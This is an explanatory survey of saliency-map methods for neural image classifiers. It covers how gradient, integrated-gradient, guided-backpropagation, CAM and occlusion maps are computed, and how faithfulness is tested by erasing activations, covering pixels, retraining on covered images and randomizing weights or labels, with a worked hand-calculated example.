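# Testing whether saliency maps depend on the model or the data by erasing activations

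## Saliency maps, and what it means for one to depend on the model or on the data

A saliency map scores each part of a neural network's input. The scores are intended to measure how much each part mattered to the network's output. For a photograph, they usually appear as a heatmap over the picture, brightest where the scores are highest. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) traces the demand for such maps to 2012, when the network AlexNet far outperformed its rivals at naming the objects in photographs, using a chain of calculations too long for anyone to follow. Developers now use saliency maps to debug classifiers and to look for biases in training sets. In medical imaging, doctors may take them as a sign of which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

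Suppose a network labels a photograph "heron" and the heatmap outlines the bird. The network may have recognized the heron by its shape. But it may instead have relied on the reeds and the water, and the heatmap method may outline whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of the network. In that case the outline carries information about the photograph but none about the network. The concern about what the network relies on is as old as the maps themselves. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether a classifier locates the object or is "just using the surrounding context". The other concern is whether the map would look any different if the network had used something else.

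### From pixels to a class score

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, usually three colour values per pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The most common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The activation of a unit in a layer is the number it computes for a given input. In a convolutional network, the type behind most of the methods described here, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the whole image. The filter's activations form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter detects its pattern.

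A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It produces a score for each class ("heron", "gull", "tennis ball"), then converts the scores into probabilities. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels on a large set of example images.

The gradient of a class score is a list of derivatives, one for each input number. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes as that number changes and the others stay fixed. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the derivatives in one pass from the output back to the input. That pass also computes the derivatives with respect to the activations in between, which some saliency methods use instead.

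### How the main kinds of map are computed

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the plain gradient map. In a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. Very close to a given image, a deep network's class score behaves approximately like such a sum, with the gradient as the weights. Each pixel's score is the largest absolute derivative across its three colour channels. This score measures sensitivity, so a small change to a high-scoring pixel would change the class score a lot.

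The second kind of map, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the corresponding input value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. This makes it closer to a measure of contribution than of sensitivity. The map also depends directly on the picture, since a pixel with the value zero scores zero in every network, trained or not.

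Both methods break down where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both maps score the input at zero, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline b (often a black image) to the actual input x:

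IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. But the scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network does with it.

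Guided backpropagation changes how derivatives pass backward through a ReLU unit. Ordinary backpropagation passes the derivative back if the unit was active in the forward pass and blocks it otherwise. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) added the condition that the derivative must also be positive. If a unit has an activation of 3 and a derivative of −0.5, the ordinary rule passes back −0.5 and the guided rule passes back 0. The resulting pictures are much sharper, but they are no longer gradients. Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

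Class activation maps (CAM) work with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that total each feature map over all positions and then take a weighted sum of the totals as the class score. The order of addition makes no difference, so one can equally take the weighted sum at each position first:

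M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ is its weight for the class. The values of M add up to the class score, excluding the bias, so the map divides that score exactly among the positions of the layer. Enlarging M to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap.

Few networks have this structure, but *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to the rest. It replaces the weight wₖ with the derivative of the class score with respect to the k-th feature map, averaged over all positions, and applies ReLU to the weighted sum to keep only evidence in favour of the class. The resulting map is coarse, a grid of 14 by 14 cells in the paper's examples. Guided Grad-CAM restores the fine detail by multiplying this map by a guided backpropagation map.

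Occlusion maps don't need derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image, ran the network again at each position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. If the probability drops, the covered patch mattered. This measures how the network responds to an altered image, whereas a gradient only extrapolates from the original. The method is slow because it takes hundreds of forward passes per image, and Bau points out that the choice of a grey square over a circle or a blur is arbitrary.

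### What a map can depend on

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a saliency method as a function g(f, x) of the network f and the input x. The definition doesn't require g to use both. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image, produces a good-looking map while ignoring f. The gradient of a purely linear network, f(x) = w · x, doesn't depend on x. It is always w, so every image gets the same map.

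A saliency map can depend on the network's architecture and on its weights. The architecture is the number, type and arrangement of the layers, and it is set before training starts. The weights hold what the network has learned. The labels on the training images can affect the map only through the weights, so a map that doesn't depend on the weights doesn't depend on the labels either. But a map might depend on the weights and very little on the labels, for example if it mostly reflects filters for simple textures that the network would have learned under almost any labelling.

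The architecture is the easiest of these to overlook. A convolutional network with random weights still combines neighbouring pixels, and a map made from it can show a recognizable object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) accept that such a map may be informative about the architecture, but they would use it only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. It is not enough for the heron, because the same architecture could learn to rely on the bird or on the water.

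The word "data" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Adebayo and colleagues use it for the training data, and in their experiments specifically the training labels, so they consider a map bad if it is independent of the data. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, use it for the input. They want maps to give information about the data in relation to the model, "not just the data in isolation", so they consider a map bad if it depends only on the input. The two complaints sound contradictory but are often about the same map. An edge detector's output, for example, is determined entirely by the input and doesn't depend on the training data at all.

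"Model" is nearly as ambiguous, since it can mean the weights, the architecture or the computation the network performs on one image. Here, a map is model-dependent if, for a fixed input, it changes when what the network has learned or computes changes. A map is data-dependent if it follows the content of the input regardless of what the network does with it. Dependence on the training data is a different property and needs to be spelled out in full.

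A good map also varies from one photograph to the next, but the photograph affects it through the network. A map fails if the input alone explains it. Actual maps can fall in between. Gradient times input, for example, multiplies a factor from the network by one from the picture, and either can dominate what a viewer sees.

A single heatmap cannot show whether it depends on the model or only on the data. If the network recognized a heron by its outline, a faithful map and an edge detector would both highlight the outline. Researchers can tell the two apart only by keeping the same photograph and changing the network, whether by scrambling its weights, retraining it on different labels or overwriting some of its activations during a forward pass.

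### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network actually used, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human viewer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two because either can occur without the other. If the network relied on the water to identify the heron, a heatmap of the water would be faithful even though it looks like a mistake. A crisp outline of the heron would then be plausible but unfaithful, which they consider potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the system's real reasoning.

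Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, make the same point about breast scans. A heatmap may overlap a lesion because of image structure, preprocessing or the network's built-in tendencies, without reflecting the evidence behind the prediction. They ask that an explanation identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Faithfulness is judged against the trained network rather than the task, so a classifier that is often wrong can still have faithful maps, which should show the bad evidence it relied on.

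Judging by eye that a heatmap looks sensible therefore doesn't test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot make this judgement, because if they understood the network well enough to check the explanation, they would not need one. Checking a map against a hand-drawn box around the bird has the same defect, because the box shows where a person thinks the evidence ought to be. Leavitt and Morcos add that people are especially poor judges here because gradient-based methods tend to emphasize edges, and human vision is drawn to edges too. Maps that resemble the output of an edge detector will thus seem convincing for any network.

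Not everyone ranks the two criteria this way. *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), starts from the lack of consensus on what the maps are for. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that plausibility should take precedence because people will read the maps, and it scores them by how well they agree with records of where human viewers look. That may be reasonable if the aim is to direct someone's attention to the relevant part of a picture. But a high score is very weak evidence about a network, because a record of human gaze, used as the map, would get a perfect score for any network.

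One difficulty with faithfulness is deciding what a map should be faithful to. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs receive identical maps, even if the networks differ internally. Jacovi and Goldberg find a similar assumption behind many existing tests, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Someone who cares about the internal process may reject this assumption, since two networks could reach the same answers through different computations.

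A heatmap also has room for only one number per pixel, but a network's output can depend on combinations of pixels. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, the smaller input. Setting either input to zero removes the whole output, so an occlusion map would give both a score of 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs could be switched on, a rule from the economics of cost-sharing, gives ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first and last answers "somewhat subjective". The function is completely known and none of the three answers misdescribes it, so a disagreement between two saliency maps does not by itself show that either is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and that researchers should ask how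 faithful a method is, for which networks and on which inputs.

For a real network, there is no known correct saliency map to compare a method's output with. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts from altering the input, faults in the network and faults in the saliency method, so they chose a method on mathematical grounds. Axioms such as completeness constrain how a method distributes its scores, but a heatmap can satisfy them and still mostly reflect the input image rather than the network.

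## How activations are erased, and how this differs from covering part of the input

Scrambling a network's weights or retraining it on other labels produces a different network. Activation erasure changes much less. The weights and the photograph stay as they are, and the experimenter overwrites some activations partway through a single forward pass. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the input x. Store the activations h of the chosen layer, the output y and the saliency map.
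2. Choose a mask M of the same shape as h, with a 1 for each activation to erase and a 0 for each one to keep.
3. Choose a replacement value r and write h′ = (1 − M)·h + M·r, multiplying element by element.
4. Compute the remaining layers from h′ to get a new output.
5. Compare the new output with the original one, then do the same for random masks that erase equally many activations.

If h = (4, 0, 7), M = (0, 0, 1) and r = 0, for example, the later layers receive (4, 0, 0).

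The random masks serve as a control, because almost any damage to a network can lower its score for the right class. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) uses this control for networks that read brain recordings. It counts a network as using a property of the signal only if erasing that property reliably lowers test performance, and lowers it more than a random erasure does.

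Silencing a single unit can have a large effect. *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023) silenced individual channels (feature maps) in the last convolutional layer of image classifiers. One channel responded to mashed-avocado dips, and silencing it reduced accuracy on the class "guacamole" by 84%.

### Measuring the output or recomputing the map

The guacamole experiment measured the output, which shows whether the network used the erased activations. Recomputing the saliency map from the altered run shows whether the map depends on what the network computes. If an erasure changes the output a great deal but leaves the map as it was, the map cannot have been tracking the part of the computation that changed, since the photograph and the weights were the same in both runs.

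If the map does change, that is weaker evidence in its favour. Replacing an activation with a constant makes the derivative through that unit zero, so a plain gradient map will change almost automatically, though not necessarily in the right places.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model or the data by randomizing weights and labels. Nobody appears to have published exactly the test described here, which erases activations and recomputes the map for the same photograph. Some researchers have done part of it by erasing activations and measuring the output, and others by changing the network and comparing the maps.

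### A worked example

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how erasure differs from input occlusion. It has two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(0.5 − x₂)

y = 2h₁ + h₂ − 4h₃

Unit h₃ becomes active when x₂ is missing, and it lowers the class score. At x = (1, 1), the hidden units are (1, 1, 0), so h₃ is inactive and y = 3.

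Covering the second input sets x₂ to 0. Unit h₂ then falls from 1 to 0, which lowers the output by 1, and unit h₃ rises from 0 to 0.5, which lowers it by another 2. The output is now 0, so an occlusion map gives x₂ a score of 3, equal to the entire original output. Two thirds of that score comes from h₃, which was inactive on the original input. Erasing h₂ instead lowers the output by 1, to y = 2.

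Each intervention correctly measures something different. Setting x₂ to 0 shows what the network would output for the input (1, 0). Erasing h₂ shows how much of the output of 3 came through h₂. x₂ can also be said to matter because it kept h₃ silent, but only in comparison with (1, 0). Setting x₂ to 0 while holding h₃ at its original value of 0 shows how much x₂ contributed through the units that were active, and the output then drops by 1.

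The two interventions also reveal different things about a saliency map. The last column below shows a map that copies the size of each input and ignores the network.

| Run | (h₁, h₂, h₃) | y | Gradient times input | Copy of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x = (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| x₂ set to 0 | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| h₂ erased | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

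(The second row sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero, as common software does.) Covering x₂ changes both maps, so it cannot distinguish the map that depends on the network from the one that only copies the input. Erasing h₂ can, because it changes gradient times input from (3, 1) to (2, 0) but leaves the copy at (1, 1).

In the control, erasing h₁ lowers the output by 2 and erasing h₃ doesn't change it, so erasing a randomly chosen unit lowers it by 1 on average. The network used h₂, but no more than it used an average unit.

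### The choices an experimenter has to make

Erasing activations is usually called "ablation". There is no single standard way to do it, so the ablations reported in two papers may be quite different.

The choice of layer matters because activations in different layers carry different information. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, which most later units depend on, while the last convolutional layer responds to something closer to whole objects. Each position in a late layer also depends on a wide area of the photograph, so erasing the positions over the heron in one layer may leave information about the heron in the positions around it. Some experimenters therefore erase a region in every layer.

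A heatmap scores positions, so erasing all channels at a position matches it most closely. Other experiments erase one channel at every position, the output of a whole layer, or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many activations. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a second network to rewrite the activations as a small number of learned features. Suppressing one feature at every position removed toilets from the network's labelling of a scene and left the rest nearly unchanged. Suppressing a "car" feature removed all the cars and also a van, so even a well-chosen feature may not correspond to exactly one thing.

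Zero is the most common replacement value for an erased activation. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) instead resets each unit to its activation on a reference input, an all-black image. Other options are the unit's average activation over many inputs or, as in *Inference Dynamics* (2026), activations based on a matched image without the relevant cue.

Finally, one can erase the supposed evidence to test whether it is necessary, or erase everything else to test whether it is sufficient. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as a way to find out whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) applies the same distinction to pixels. It looks for the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification, and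 for the smallest region whose removal destroys the classification. In its photograph of seals, the second region was much larger than the first, and even a person would struggle to recognize what the first region showed.

The two tests give different results when evidence is redundant. If the beak alone or the legs alone would identify the heron, erasing either one does nothing, and a necessity test wrongly suggests that the network used neither. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports pairs of units whose joint erasure did more damage than the two single erasures added together. Networks can also compensate for an erasure during the same run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this as self-repair in language models. It replaced a layer's output with other values and compared the score of the most likely next word before and after. A small drop therefore doesn't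 prove that the network ignored the erased activations. Erasing every possible group of units would resolve this, but *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so it is impractical for all but tiny networks.

### Testing maps by covering pixels

Most tests of saliency maps cover pixels instead of erasing activations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes the basic measurement as f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the input with one patch replaced. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe the same subtraction for text, with the numbers representing one word replaced by zeros. Scoring all n words of a text this way takes n + 1 forward passes.

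To grade a whole map, researchers use it to rank the pixels. For the deletion score, they replace the highest-ranked pixels first, record the class score after each step, and measure the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better, because a faithful ranking should make the class score drop sharply early on. For the insertion score, they start from a fully covered image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Some tests instead remove the lowest-ranked pixels first. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does this for up to 90% of the image and treats a high remaining probability as a sign of a good map.

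All these scores share a weakness with the occlusion maps they resemble. Bastings and Filippova point out that a drop may occur because the altered input is off-distribution (unlike the training data), not because an important feature is missing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrated this by masking pixels at random, which lowered the network's confidence quite fast at first compared with masking guided by saliency maps. Random masking scatters isolated dots over the picture, and some saliency methods also produce scattered rankings, so they can get good deletion scores partly because of the pattern of masked pixels.

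A patch that replaces part of the image can also add evidence for a class. *Real Time Image Saliency* gives the example of a green patch, which may resemble grass and raise the network's probability for "giraffe".

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the replacement value matters. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The 11 replacements included zero, the mean, random noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, so a researcher could choose one that made a favoured method look good. Poolpol and colleagues add that the results also depend on the size of the pieces covered, and on whether the confidence recorded is for the predicted class or the correct one.

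Picard and colleagues show that the problem exists even for a linear model, f(x) = w · x + b. Replacing pixel i with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best deletion order ranks pixels by that product, as gradient times input does. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the pixel's value, so the best order depends only on the weights. With w = (1, 3) and x = (6, 1), the first pixel ranks higher when pixels are replaced with zero, but the second ranks higher when noise is added.

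Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient gives the best deletion order under noise. Their proof seems to have the order backwards, since positive noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and deleting the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. Their broader point still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone under noise but not under zeros.

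Insertion rankings were much more stable, but for the bad reason that insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly get the network away from off-distribution images. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler, and 80% of the score accumulated while the images were still far off-distribution. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images still close to normal.

No existing fill for the covered part of an image both removed the information there and kept the image close to the training distribution. Fills that removed more information moved the image further from that distribution. With most fills, networks made confident predictions even on images made only of filler. Picard and colleagues therefore computed a filler image for each network that brings the activations of its second-to-last layer to zero, which has the same effect as erasing them. These images varied greatly between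 networks, so one network's filler does not work as a blank image for another. The computed fills gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data than the fixed fills did.

### Retraining the network on covered images

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), proposed by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, handles the off-distribution problem differently, by retraining the network. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trained a new network on the modified images and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, low accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried important information. Many popular saliency methods did no better than random rankings.

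That result counts less against the maps than it seems to, because the maps explain the original network, while ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained one. If the original classifier recognized herons only by the beak, a faithful map would mark only the beak. A new network trained on beakless herons could learn to use the legs and do just as well, so ROAR would give the faithful map a bad score. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) leaves ROAR out of its benchmark for this reason, arguing that ROAR can assess only whether a map is right about the data, whereas the maps in the benchmark are meant to describe a model.

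Cai, Ardoin and colleagues identify a second distortion in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Some parts of an object count as evidence for a rival class and so receive negative scores. ROAR removes the most positive pixels first and leaves these parts in place, so the new network can learn from them. In a demonstration with integrated gradients, removing 90% of the pixels in ROAR's order left negatively scored pixels that still outlined a kite. When the researchers instead removed pixels in order of absolute score, accuracy fell to 6% below the level for random removal.

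Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, then retraining on those pixels. This tests whether the pixels are sufficient for classification rather than necessary. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was over 20% higher than with ROAR's removal order. They also propose retraining only the final classification layer, which is about 100 times faster and keeps most of the original network, so the results reveal more about that network and less about the dataset.

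### More realistic and more targeted replacements

Other repairs leave the network unchanged and either improve the fill or discount its effects. In an early example, *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) keep the crude fill but multiply the network's confidence in each altered image by a separate detector's score for how normal the image looks. The score runs from 0 for a fully grey image to 1 for the original.

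Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, replace the missing pixels with realistic content from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. Their method, FUD, keeps the retained pixels fixed and lets the generator complete the rest, while a further term steers the new content away from the class under test. They object particularly to black fill because, if a classifier has to tell black cats from white ones, blacking out part of a black cat may make it look even more like a black cat.

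On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, an automatic detector separated ordinary deletion and insertion images from real photographs with a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.69 for FUD's images. Zhu and colleagues also measured how steadily the network's confidence declined as they removed more of the image, with 1 meaning a decline at every step. FUD raised this value from 0.22 to 0.69 for integrated gradients. FUD takes a few seconds of computation per image at each step, while writing zeros takes almost no time.

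The detector scores are good evidence that the images are more normal, although 0.69 is still well above chance. The steadier decline is weaker evidence that the test is better. FUD's fill pushes the prediction away from the class, and each step adds more of it, so confidence might fall steadily even for a poor map.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, use an adversarial copy of the input, which differs from the original by tiny changes chosen to make the network fail. They build the altered input as

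x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·x_adv

This is the formula for activation erasure, applied to the input. Hsieh and colleagues compare the accuracy after replacing the highest-ranked features with the accuracy after replacing the lowest-ranked ones. For a random ranking the gap should be zero, and AIM generally came closer to zero than writing zeros or interpolating from neighbouring values. They also checked whether the two orders of replacement ranked the saliency methods similarly. AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature. For images alone, it was the most consistent in only 5 of 9, and interpolation in the other 4.

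Which saliency method ranked first again depended on the fill. In all six domains, covering images, audio and brain recordings, the top method under AIM differed from the top method under either of the other two fills. For images, a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM ranked first under AIM, while plain Grad-CAM ranked first under the other two.

The linear model suggests why, since a small adversarial change of size ε lowers the output by ε|wᵢ|, which makes the absolute gradient the best ranking under AIM. In the audio and brain-recording domains, the methods that scored best under AIM were all variants of the gradient without multiplication by the input. AIM seems to measure how sensitive the network is to small changes in a feature, which is legitimate to measure but differs from what the network would do if the feature were absent.

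### The choice between the model and the data

FUD is meant to avoid a dilemma that also arises with tabular data. Crude fills produce impossible inputs, while realistic fills bring in correlations from the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) analyses this dilemma for Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. Computing them requires choosing what the network receives in place of the features still hidden.

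The interventional approach draws the hidden features independently of the known ones. This can create what earlier critics called "impossible data points", such as a tall adult with the weight of a baby. The observational approach draws the hidden features from the values that usually accompany the known ones. This keeps the inputs realistic, but a feature can get credit for the information it carries about other features, even if the model never uses it.

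Chen and colleagues showed this with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional Shapley value was correctly zero. Its observational Shapley value was not zero, because body mass index correlates with features that the model uses, and the scores of those other features were lower as a result.

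They conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose. For a bank's loan model, they ranked each applicant's features and set the top ones to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell far more when they used the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the interventional score, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average μᵢ.

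Their other case favours the observational approach. They took activity measurements for 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because the trained model had picked some genes from correlated groups and ignored others that mattered just as much. That ranking is more useful to a biologist who wants to know which genes matter rather than which ones the model happened to use.

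"Data" here means the correlations among features across many inputs, a third meaning distinct from the individual input and the training labels. A map that is "true to the data" in this sense may still vary with the network. But it can also mark evidence that the network never used, so being true to the data is a poor guide to faithfulness.

The observational approach has practical problems too. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the approach is highly sensitive to sparse data and can give counterintuitive scores. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) still describes the choice between the two approaches as an ongoing debate.

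Picard and colleagues give an example of the same problem in photographs. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, so the test removes it. A generative model then fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The classifier's output doesn't change, so the faithful map fails the test. FUD's term against the class is meant to prevent this, but it makes the fill depend on the classifier being studied.

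### Why erased activations can be off-distribution too

Erasing activations leaves the photograph intact, but it can put the network in a state that no photograph would produce. The later layers were trained on activations that the earlier layers computed together, and erasing some of them breaks up that combination. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) lists this distribution shift among the caveats for erasing components of language models.

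Even in the worked example, erasing h₂ leaves the hidden units in a state that no input can produce, (1, 0, 0). For h₁ to be 1, x₁ must be 1. Then h₂ can be 0 only if x₂ is at most 0, and h₃ can be 0 only if x₂ is at least 0.5. The result, y = 2, is still easy to interpret because the output layer only adds up the contributions. In a deep network, many more layers would process the impossible state, and part of their response could be an artefact.

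A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its pattern is missing, so zero is an ordinary value for a single unit, but zeros in every channel across half the image are unusual. In a layer without a ReLU, an activation might always lie between 4 and 6, so setting it to 0 would send the next layer an extreme value instead of a neutral one. Replacing an activation with its average can also produce a value the unit never takes, such as 5 for a unit that always outputs either 0 or 10.

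Some concepts have no value that means absence. *LIBERTy* (2026) evaluates a method that removes every trace of a concept that a linear classifier could detect in the activations, then compares the model's predictions before and after. The paper uses this method only on a disease dataset, where a patient can lack a symptom. It treats erasure as ill-defined for concepts such as gender or occupation, where the alternative to one value is another value.

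The dilemma that Chen and colleagues describe also applies inside the network. Replacing an erased activation with the value that the remaining activations predict would keep the state realistic, but if the prediction is accurate, the erasure removes almost nothing.

Random masks help with part of the problem. They also produce unnatural states, so if the real mask causes a larger drop than random masks do, the difference is harder to attribute to damage alone. But the random masks should match the real mask in shape as well as size. The pixel experiments showed that scattered and solid gaps have different effects, and the same may well be true of positions in a feature map.

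Unrealistic activations are a bigger problem for conclusions about the output than for conclusions about the map. The output may drop because the new activations are unrealistic, not because evidence was lost. But if the output changes and the map stays exactly the same, the map did not depend on the erased activations, however unrealistic their replacements were. A changed map is harder to interpret, since the saliency method may be responding to the unrealistic activations.

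## Tests that randomize the weights or the training labels

The first test that measured whether a saliency map depends on the model was much cruder and less targeted than erasing a few activations. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map from a trained network, destroyed what the network had learned, computed the map again for the same image and measured how similar the two maps were. A map that stays the same is useless for debugging, because a network that had learned nothing would produce it too.

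### The two tests

In the weight test, the experimenter replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, recomputes the map, and repeats this for each layer down to the input. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. It took 17 steps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. They also tested smaller networks, some convolutional and some fully connected, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

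For the label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has to memorize its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The paper then compared this network's maps with those of a properly trained network on the same test images. This comparison can detect maps that depend on the weights but not on the labels. If a network trained on CT scans with random diagnoses yields the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

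Both tests need a measure of similarity between maps, and much of the later dispute is about which one to use. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, and equals 1 for identical maps. A fourth measure, HOG similarity, correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. When Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with pure noise, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

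### The results of 2018

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the randomization proceeded. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed in any network, even after the weights in every layer were random. In one example, a trained network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a fully random network.

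Grad-CAM passed, but less clearly than its reputation suggests. Its SSIM curve was at the top of the plot, with those of the two methods that failed.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the similarity measure. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognizable after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the maps remained similar by three of the four measures. But the fourth, signed rank correlation, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This happens because both methods multiply a gradient term by the input. Take an image x = (0, 0, 9, 8) and two random "gradients", (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). The products are (0, 0, 9, −8) and (0, 0, −9, 8), which have opposite signs but identical absolute values. The effect is strongest for images like MNIST digits, where the background is zero.

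The label test gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, many values changed sign but the digit stayed visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

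### Why some maps resemble an edge detector's output

The methods that failed were also the ones whose maps most resembled the output of an edge detector, as measured by SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the convolutional architecture, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The derivative at a pixel is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ

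where a is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Only the on-off pattern of the neighbouring units matters. Inside a uniform region, every pixel has the same pattern and so the same derivative. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

This explains why edges appear, but not why guided backpropagation fails randomization tests that the plain gradient passes. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves that in a random network with one wide hidden layer, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input. The same holds for some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution.

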